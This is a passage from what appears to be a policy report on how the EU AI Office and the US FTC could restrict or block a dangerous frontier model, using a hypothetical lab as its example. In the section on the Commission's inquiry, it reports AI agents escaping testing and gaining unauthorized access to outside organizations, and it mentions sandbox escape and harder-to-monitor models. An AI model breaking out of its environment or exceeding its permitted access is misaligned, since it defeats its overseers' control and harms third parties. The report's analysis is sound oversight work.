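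Under *Article 92* in the same online edition, the AI Office can also test the model, but only after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test for compliance only if the documents were insufficient, but this condition doesn't apply when it is investigating a systemic risk.

The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the provider can't study the questions and train the model to pass them. Outside experts can carry out the tests, though the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Officials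 could therefore rerun Tarn's biological test with the safeguards on and off instead of relying on the company's account of its score.

### An alert from the scientists, or a settlement

A panel of scientists can also prompt an investigation. It has 60 independent AI experts, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert requires a simple majority of the members under the rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel needs 31 votes.

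The Commission can act without an alert and doesn't have to act on one. But officials who ignored an alert from 31 scientists would have trouble justifying that decision if the model later caused harm.

Before each formal step, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The last dialogue, held before the Office requests measures, can end in a settlement. Tarn might offer to block questions about pathogens for its European customers until the outside laboratory had finished. The Commission could make that commitment binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and so avoid a formal finding that they broke the law.

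A settlement would let Tarn keep its model on sale and the Commission avoid a lawsuit, but breaking a commitment isn't on the Act's list of conduct that can lead to a fine. If Tarn quietly unblocked the questions, the procedural rules would let the Commission reopen the case, but it would probably have to prove an infringement or request a new measure before it could fine the company.

### What justifies a withdrawal

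*Article 93* sets out the measures that the Commission can request, and the conditions differ.

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and a European representative | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Reduce a systemic risk | The same, and an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
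| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |

The first measure doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. If Tarn neglected those duties, the Commission couldn't use this measure to order it to comply. It would have to evaluate the model and request mitigation, restrict or withdraw the model, or fine Tarn for the breach.

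The second oddity is that mitigation, the milder step, has a stricter condition than withdrawal. Wilson Sonsini describes withdrawal as available "in serious cases", which is a sensible prediction of how the Commission will behave, but the article contains no such words. On a literal reading, the Commission could withdraw a model because its provider had no copyright policy, even if it had never tested the model. A court would almost certainly reject that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission would have to show that no milder measure would work, and setting a deadline for the provider to write the policy obviously would work.

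The case is harder when officials suspect a model is dangerous but haven't tested it. The provider could argue that withdrawal needs at least as much evidence as mitigation, since the legislators can't have meant to make the harsher measure easier to impose. The Commission could answer that they left the condition out so that it could act when a provider refuses access or when testing would take too long. The wording favours the Commission, but its lawyers would find a withdrawal much easier to defend if it had evaluated the model first.

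Courts have let the EU act on incomplete evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to public health. The judges held that the EU can act before anyone has conclusively proved a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical one. By that standard, a score of 27 that a second laboratory had reproduced might well justify withdrawing Tarn's model until the safeguards were ready, but a general argument that models of this size are dangerous would not.

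### A request backed by fines

Providers must comply with the measures the Commission "requests", because *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble that also treats failure to comply with a requested measure as grounds for a fine.

Article 101 of the Act sets a single maximum fine for model providers of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies equally to refusing documents, refusing access to a model and ignoring a request to withdraw one. Christoph gives the same figures for most breaches, but incorrectly gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the lower figures under Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national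 authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum fine under Article 101 | Maximum for refusing information if the 1% figure were right |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €500 million |

The two limits in Article 101, €15 million and 3% of annual turnover, are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies and reaches 7.5% for one with €200 million. For a company with €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's penalty for a single violation. The mistake about the lower tier therefore matters most to the largest labs. A lab with €50 billion in turnover that believed the 1% figure would underestimate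 its maximum fine for withholding test results by €1 billion.

Whether a €1.5 billion fine would make a lab withdraw its model depends on what the model earns. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of worldwide revenue. If a company makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, that equals about 44 days of EU sales, and if the model accounts for half of those sales, about 88 days of the model's EU sales. A lab that expected to pay the maximum once could therefore take in more than the fine by keeping the model on sale for more than three months. A conglomerate has less reason to do this, because the Commission calculates the fine on all its turnover. Most of Alphabet's turnover comes from advertising, for example, and Christoph estimates that a 3% fine would cost it more than €9 billion.

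A daily penalty would close this gap. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting amounts, but it doesn't clearly authorize them or give a rate. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, allows up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, or nearly €7 million a day for the company with €50 billion in annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the Commission would probably have to make a second request and begin a second case.

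A fine could also be hard to collect from a lab with no European assets, since American courts don't usually enforce foreign governments' fines. But few labs would want to defy the Commission while selling openly in Europe. Their business customers there, especially banks, would have strong reasons to stop using a model that the Commission had told the lab to withdraw.

### How long a withdrawal would take

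The Act sets no minimum time for most of the procedure. The main exception is the provider's right to a hearing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 18 gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

With a reasonably cooperative provider and officials who make the case their priority, the steps might take this long:

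| Step | Minimum in the rules | Fast estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and study the reply | None | 2 weeks |
| Consult the AI Board and get access to the model | None | 1 week |
| Test the model | None | 3 weeks |
| Hear the provider | 10 working days, unless urgent | 2 weeks |
| Draft and adopt the request | None | 1 week |
| Give the provider time to comply | None | 1 week |

That makes ten weeks from first concern to withdrawal, or six if the Commission skips the evaluation and relies on the provider's documents. Either would be quick for the Commission. Its powers began on 2 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report from mid-October that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. By then, more than ten weeks after the powers began,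 the inquiry had reached only the first row of the table.

The procedural rules let the Commission request measures before it opens a fining case, so the longer process of imposing a fine doesn't delay a withdrawal. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes, and give access to the file, partly through outside lawyers who may not show their client everything. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

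### The emergency order

Article 5(3) of the same rules lets the Commission act much faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

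If Ines sent her test results to the AI Office's whistleblower channel, its officials could act on them without running a full evaluation. They would need to check that the results were genuine, have a scientist read them, and argue that Tarn had failed in its duty to reduce a systemic risk. With enough political will, they might have an order ready within a week or two.

But the legal basis for the order is uncertain. The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures, unlike the DSA and the EU's main competition regulation. The Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, which may fill in the details of an act but may not add to its essential content. The relevant clause of the Act provides for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" in cases that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that banning its product from a market of some 450 million people goes beyond a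 procedural arrangement.

The provider could also point out that Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission has one good answer to both objections, which is that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and an interim order is an urgent use of that power. A court might accept this, but the Commission would be safer citing Article 93 in the order as well. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the clause while the rules were still a draft, so the labs can't say it surprised them.

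### Going to court afterwards

A provider normally has two months to challenge a withdrawal order in the General Court, and the order stays in force while the case is pending. To have it suspended, the provider must show that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the public interest. EU judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable harm unless it threatens a company's survival. OpenAI or Google would struggle to meet that test over a single model in a single market. A small lab with only one product, like Tarn, might have a better chance.

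Pfizer failed to get the antibiotic ban suspended in 1999, and the ban stayed in place for the three years the court took to decide the case. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then. So if the Commission withdraws a model, the first few weeks of argument will probably decide the matter in practice, whatever the court later rules.

Fines receive closer review. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or even increase them.

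### What the Commission did with the Digital Services Act

The Commission's record under the DSA, whose duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, is the closest guide to how it will behave. Christoph notes that it opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. The case against X, opened in December 2023, led to the first fine in December 2025, of €120 million, for breaches that included a misleading system of verification badges. At that pace, a lab could release several generations of models before it paid a fine.

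A second case went much faster. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment of the app. On 22 April it threatened to suspend the reward programme as an interim measure, and TikTok suspended the programme two days later. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August.

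The threat of an order against TikTok achieved in a week what the fine against X took two years to achieve, and the Commission never had to issue the order. It could use the same approach on an AI lab, though a lab would fight harder for its flagship model than TikTok did for a minor feature. The Commission also had clearer legal authority against TikTok than it would have against a lab. However, the AI Act lets it request a model's withdrawal directly, while under the DSA it must go through a national authority and a judge to take a whole platform offline.

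Politics may slow the Commission down in either field. The leading labs are American, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that recent EU antitrust fines on US technology companies have annoyed President Trump. Withdrawing a flagship American model would be a bigger step than any of those fines, and the Commission's political leaders would have to defend it alongside the AI Office's scientists.

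### Is the AI Office big enough?

Only part of the AI Office works on these rules. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a narrower count of 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

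Critics have called this too few for years. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, described the office as "massively understaffed" when it had about 85 people, and wanted more than 200 working on the AI rules. He pointed out that Britain's equivalent institute already had over 150 staff and no comparable law to enforce. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Christoph). Hiring is an obstacle as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had been unable to fill senior posts, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. The complaints continued after enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in October of its pace and resources.

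Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford to the adviser's post. It can call on the scientific panel and hire outside evaluators.

The 71 officials are probably enough to handle a single withdrawal. A dozen specialists could test one model, and the Commission has plenty of lawyers. The staff shortage is a bigger problem for identifying which model to test. According to Cornelißen, the AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers. That leaves about two officials per provider, and many of them also handle copyright and documentation.

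That makes the office dependent on what the labs tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from November in which Pour Demain, two other organizations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The capacity to verify claims may matter more, since officials are unlikely to withdraw a model over a test score they can't check.

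### The model outside Europe

The Commission's power under Article 93 applies to a particular model, so a lab that had to withdraw its newest model could go on selling the previous version. McNeil describes the power too broadly in writing that Brussels can cut off companies' access to the EU market.

The power also applies only within the EU. If the Commission withdrew Tarn's model, Tarn could block European customers and keep selling it in the United States, Britain and Asia. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location.

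The order would therefore do little to reduce the risk behind Tarn's score of 27. Someone outside the EU could still use the model to design a pathogen, and the resulting epidemic could reach Europe.

A withdrawal might still have effects abroad. Tarn would have to explain to its American customers why Europe had judged the model too dangerous to sell. Because the European market is large, Tarn might also finish the laboratory's checks so that it could sell one version everywhere. But if Europe brought in only a small share of its revenue, the founder could give up those sales and change nothing.

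## Whether European powers reach training and unreleased models

The Commission's case for withdrawing a model is strongest when Europeans can already use it. Its power over a model that is still in training, or that a lab keeps for its own staff, is much less clear. The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, but some of the duties it gives those companies concern risks that arise during development. Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and calls the Act's application to internal use an open question, on which no court has ruled.

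### The case for a start at release

Article 2 applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. While Tarn is training its model in California, it isn't supplying the model to anyone in Europe.

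The definition of a provider supports the same conclusion. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market. So even a lab that already sells one model in Europe is arguably not yet the provider of a successor still in training.

Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise describes the duties as applying to providers "placing such a model on the Union market".

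The Act covers an AI system once a company puts it into service, even if only for the company's own use. Article 2 has no such wording for models, which suggests that the legislators left out internal use of models on purpose.

### The case for an earlier start

Several duties make little sense if they begin only at release. For example, providers must notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold, and according to the Act's preamble, they can know this before training ends. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and the preamble calls for evaluations, particularly before the first release.

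Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes the provider's later work on the model. Signatories to the Code of Practice likewise undertake to manage systemic risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models, and how they intend to develop it further over the next six months.

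But neither document can extend the Act. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, which the Court of Justice can reject, and the Code is voluntary.

The provisions fit together best if a lab's duties begin when it releases a model in Europe but cover what it did beforehand. The lab would have to show that it had evaluated the model and kept it secure during training, a duty that wouldn't apply if it never launched there. After a launch, the Commission could penalize the lab for careless training, but it couldn't halt a training run. The notification duty fits this reading less well because it can fall due months before a launch, so it would have to apply to any lab that plans to sell in Europe.

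### A model that never leaves the lab

Suppose Tarn decides not to sell its model and gives it to its own engineers as a coding agent. Pistillo shows how the Act might still apply. Labs rarely use a model without building it into a system with access to files, code and computing power, and the Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". Under the preamble, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts the system into service. Tarn's coding agent could therefore bring the model within the Act even if Tarn never sells it.

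The same passage of the preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only summarizes Tarn's staff meetings would fall within the exception. But the Commission could argue that a model that helps build the next model Tarn sells is essential to providing a product.

Tarn might reply that its engineers are doing research. Article 2(6) exempts models that a lab develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a chemical a year. The nearest AI equivalent might be a small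 model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception. A model that speeds up the training of commercial models would not qualify.

Pistillo admits the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a purely scientific finding about how models work may later improve a product.

Geography is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. Tarn isn't using the agent "in the Union" if everyone who uses it is in California, but Pistillo's argument applies as soon as engineers in a Dublin office use it too. He also points to a clause that covers foreign AI systems whose output someone uses in the EU, such as research that an internal agent produces in California and Tarn shares with its Dublin staff. However, that clause concerns systems, and the duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models, so it may not trigger them. A lab could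 avoid the question by blocking its European offices from using the model.

A lab can also sell its model everywhere except Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when the licence for its Llama 3.2 image models gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU. If Tarn did this, the Act's duties for model providers wouldn't apply to it, even on the broadest reading. If another company built Tarn's model into a product and sold it in Europe, even though Tarn had clearly excluded Europe, that company would count as the model's provider under the guidelines. The Commission could then tell that company, but not Tarn, to withdraw the model.

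| Situation | If the Act starts at release | If it also covers development and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn is training a model that it plans to sell in Europe | Outside the Act for now | Inside from the start of pre-training |
| Only staff in California use the model | Outside | Probably outside |
| Staff in a Dublin office use it too | Outside | Probably inside |
| Tarn sells the model only outside Europe | Outside | Outside |

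### The first requests for information

The Commission began using its new powers before a court had settled the question. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, also puts them in that week.

The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv, but sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, didn't name those developers, and their number isn't public. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. So Cornelißen's figure of more than 30 recipients refers to the copyright requests.

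The safety questions covered three topics:

- how labs prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor a model's use after release

The first two concern development at least as much as sales. Constantin reports that Virkkunen later said the security questions also cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A lab could object that the Commission has no authority over its test environments, but it would risk a dispute with its regulator over a questionnaire.

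### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission made further requests in October, demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (9 October 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

According to a report that Uuk summarizes, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

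Press accounts of the inquiry mostly don't name the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes Anthropic's only as a recent model. The names matter less to the legal dispute than the fact that both incidents happened during testing, before the labs had put the models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

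An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into a company with European customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but the Act's text gives it little support. Breaking into a company's servers isn't supplying it with a model in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but that term refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither lab planned for its agents to leave.

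The Commission would have a better argument if the labs have since released the same models in Europe. It could then say that Article 55 required the labs to assess the risks of development, including an escape, and that they failed to do so. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

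The labs could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its power to impose fines began, even though their duties are older. The incidents were already public on 31 July, when Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported Commission officials' reaction to them. This timing may be one reason the Commission asked what the labs have changed since, because a failure that continued into August would be easier to penalize.

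The inquiry also coincided with wider concern about unreleased models. The European Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Bot Mutiny says the experts were worried that many incidents may go unreported. Much of the work on self-improvement uses unreleased models inside American labs, where the Commission's authority is weakest.

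By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (quoted in Stanciuc). Four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had asked questions but had not publicly ordered any lab to change anything. If it opens a case and fines either company, the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far the Act covers model development.

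### Could the Commission forbid a first release?

Read literally, Article 93 could cover a launch that hasn't happened yet. It lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market" of a model, and a company first makes a model available when it releases it. The interim measures in the Commission's procedural rules could also cover a future launch.

But an interim measure requires a prima facie infringement, and Article 93 is addressed to providers. If the duties start at release, a lab that hasn't released a model has broken none of them and isn't yet that model's provider. The Commission would then have to argue that the lab is about to break the law.

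That argument would be strongest in the last few days before a European launch. Suppose Tarn has announced a date, and Ines has sent the AI Office the test score of 27. The Commission could say that Tarn has already failed to reduce a systemic risk, and that officials shouldn't have to wait for the first customer. A judge might well agree, given the ruling in the Pfizer case. But no court has ruled on the argument, and the Commission's lawyers would probably prefer to prepare an order and issue it on launch day.

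Waiting until release does little harm if Tarn runs the model on its own servers, because Tarn can still withdraw it. If Tarn publishes the weights, thousands of people could have copies before the order arrives, and nobody can reverse that. A power that starts at release is therefore least useful when the weights are published.

The Commission could also tell Tarn privately that it intends to act on launch day. Tarn would probably postpone the European launch, since few customers would sign up for a model they might lose within hours. Tarn could still finish training, let its engineers use the model and release it in the United States on schedule.

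## Consumer protection law as a way to block a launch

If Tarn violates its own framework by launching a model, the frontier AI laws of California and New York allow only fines. Both states and the federal government also have general consumer protection laws that allow injunctions. These laws apply to almost any business and have no compute threshold, and some let an authority go to court before a company has broken the law. But anyone who used one against Tarn would have to show that releasing a dangerous model is the kind of wrong the law forbids.

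### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer of consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and unfairness and deception have separate legal tests.

A company deceives consumers if it says, leaves out or does something that is likely to mislead a person acting reasonably about a material point. According to the FTC's policy statement on deception, a point is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

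A practice is unfair only if it meets all three parts of another test:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

The FTC set out these criteria in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote them into the Act in 1994. In the letter, the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms", but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". In a dispute over an untested model, the FTC would rely on the footnote to answer the developer's argument that the harm is speculative.

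### Suing before the violation

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction. The agency must have reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" (US Code, GovInfo) a law it enforces, and that stopping the company would be in the public interest. The judge then considers how likely the FTC is to win the case and compares the harm of granting the order with the harm of refusing it.

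Section 13(b) doesn't require the FTC to show irreparable harm, a part of the ordinary test for preliminary injunctions that is awkward to apply to a model nobody has used. A developer might argue that the ordinary test applies anyway, because the Supreme Court applied it to the federal labour board's requests for injunctions in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). But the labour statute only requires an order to be "just and proper", while section 13(b) sets out its own test.

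Courts have read "about to violate" narrowly. *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook* (Linebaugh 2019) describes a case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, which had stopped the conduct five years before the FTC sued over it. A federal appeals court held that the phrase covers "existing or impending conduct", and that a past violation that might recur is not enough. Another court said the phrase "evokes imminence".

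Tarn's launch, announced for next week, is plainly impending. If a model still has four months of training left and no launch date, its launch probably isn't impending, and nobody is selling anything to consumers at that stage. Section 13(b) is therefore much better suited to stopping a release than to stopping training.

If the FTC gets a temporary order before starting an administrative case, it must start one within 20 days at most or the order lapses. In "proper cases" it can ask the court for a permanent injunction instead. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the agency can't use section 13(b) to recover money, but the ruling didn't take away its power to seek injunctions.

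A developer that ignored an injunction would be in contempt of court. The judge could raise the fines until obeying cost less than paying them, since contempt fines have no cap like SB 53's $1 million limit. The judge could also jail an executive who kept refusing to comply.

### Tarn breaks a published promise

Suppose Tarn has published the precise framework, which requires a model that scores 27 to wait for the outside laboratory. A week before the launch, Ines sends her evidence to the FTC.

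The FTC would argue that Tarn's conduct was deceptive. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and a broken safety promise is no different in principle. Tarn would reply that its customers are buying a coding assistant and don't care about biological tests. That might be true of a hobbyist, but a bank or a hospital might care a good deal. The FTC also presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

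The FTC's bigger problem is justifying a block on the launch as the remedy. Tarn's launch would be deceptive because customers believe the laboratory has checked the model, and Tarn could correct that belief for new customers with one sentence on its website. Customers who had already paid for a year might still have a complaint, but a judge could protect them by ordering Tarn to let them cancel.

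Deception law could therefore force Tarn to admit what it was doing. Tarn might delay the launch out of embarrassment, but if its founder were willing to make the admission, it could probably launch on time.

State law does help the FTC in one way, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Previously, a lab could avoid breaking a safety promise by never making one. The FTC could use the framework as evidence of what the company told its customers. It would gain little from one as vague as Tarn's second draft, under which the company merely considers its test results.

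### A dangerous model and no promise

Suppose Tarn adopted the vague draft, published the score of 27 and announced the launch. Tarn would have deceived nobody, so the FTC would have to argue that the launch was unfair, and most of the potential victims have never used Tarn's model.

The ban on unfair practices can protect people who aren't customers. The FTC's 1980 letter cites a 1973 case against Philip Morris, which had distributed free razor blades in a way that could put them in small children's hands. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let users create and send cheques without properly checking that they owned the accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and an appeals court held the website's owner responsible even though other people had committed the fraud. Similarly, Tarn couldn't defeat an unfairness claim simply by pointing out that a terrorist would be the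 one to release the pathogen.

The second part of the test is easy to meet, since bystanders can't avoid an epidemic by choosing a different chatbot.

The third part depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is selling the model at all, the benefits include everything the model does for its users. The agency also counts the burdens its remedy would impose, including "reduced incentives to innovation". Its case would be stronger if it objected only to releasing the model before the laboratory had finished its work. The benefit would then be two months' use of the new model instead of the old one, which is much easier to outweigh.

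The first part is the hardest to meet, because the injury must be "likely". Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that Tarn's model will contribute to an attack killing 100,000 people in its first year. The expected number of deaths is 100, which would be alarming for any consumer product, but there is a 99.9% chance that no such attack happens.

In 2016, in a case against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed patients' files, the FTC argued that the severity of a harm can make up for its low probability. An appeals court suspended the agency's order later that year and said it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 the court threw the order out for a different reason, so it never settled what "likely" means.

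The 2018 ruling also affects how the FTC should word an injunction. The FTC had ordered LabMD to maintain reasonable data security without saying what that involved, and the court found the order too vague to enforce. An order to wait for a named laboratory's confirmation would be much clearer than one to make a model "reasonably safe", which might fail for the same reason.

The FTC can find rare injuries substantial once they have happened. In *International Harvester* (1984), it considered tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver when someone opened the fuel cap. About a dozen serious injuries, including at least one death, had occurred among some 1.3 million tractors, and the agency found the injury substantial. With a new AI model, the FTC would have test scores and forecasts instead of accident reports.

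The FTC might also be reluctant to judge the science. Its 1980 letter says that action might not be appropriate where another agency has primary responsibility for a health or safety matter. The letter's example is a petition about aerosol propellants, which the FTC turned down because bodies with more suitable expertise were studying them. But no federal agency has primary responsibility for catastrophic risks from AI models, so the FTC would have no obvious body to defer to if it declined to act on Tarn.

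### The request to halt GPT-4

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group, filed a complaint with the FTC. In the complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP urged the agency to investigate the company and "enjoin further commercial releases of GPT-4". The group wanted the halt to last until safeguards were in place, according to Meyer's *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023).

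The complaint relied partly on OpenAI's own description of the dangers, including a warning that AI systems could entrench ideologies and untruths. Such disclosures are useful evidence, and the release reports that California now requires could serve the same purpose. But CAIDP accused OpenAI of failing to meet the standard that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", which came from the FTC's advice to businesses. That advice wasn't binding, and proof that GPT-4 was hard to explain would not have shown that it was likely to injure anyone.

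Anyone can complain to the FTC, but the agency doesn't have to act on a complaint. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for documents, with questions about data security and false statements about real people. The investigation did not delay the company's products. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o the following May.

### Deleted models and a five-year ban

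The FTC has made companies destroy AI models, though for reasons unrelated to what the models could do. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on, but it was on by default for many of them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as photos it had kept after people closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

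Deletion is meant to stop a company from keeping the product of data it obtained unlawfully. If Tarn had trained on private messages after promising customers it wouldn't, deleting the model would destroy the results of a $150 million run, and it would be hard to remove only the influence of those messages. But the remedy depends on how the lab got its data, whether or not the model is dangerous, so the FTC couldn't use it against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained text.

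The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to an order stopping the use of a system because it is dangerous. From 2012 to 2020 the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched and accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl. It called Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable precautions unfair. In December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them.

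The FTC can seek a ban on an AI system because of the harm it does, but the ban on Rite Aid came more than three years after the company had stopped using the system. Rite Aid, Everalbum and WW International all settled. A frontier lab would be more likely to fight, and a judge would then have to decide whether the FTC Act allows such remedies when a company objects.

### The FTC reverses itself on Rytr

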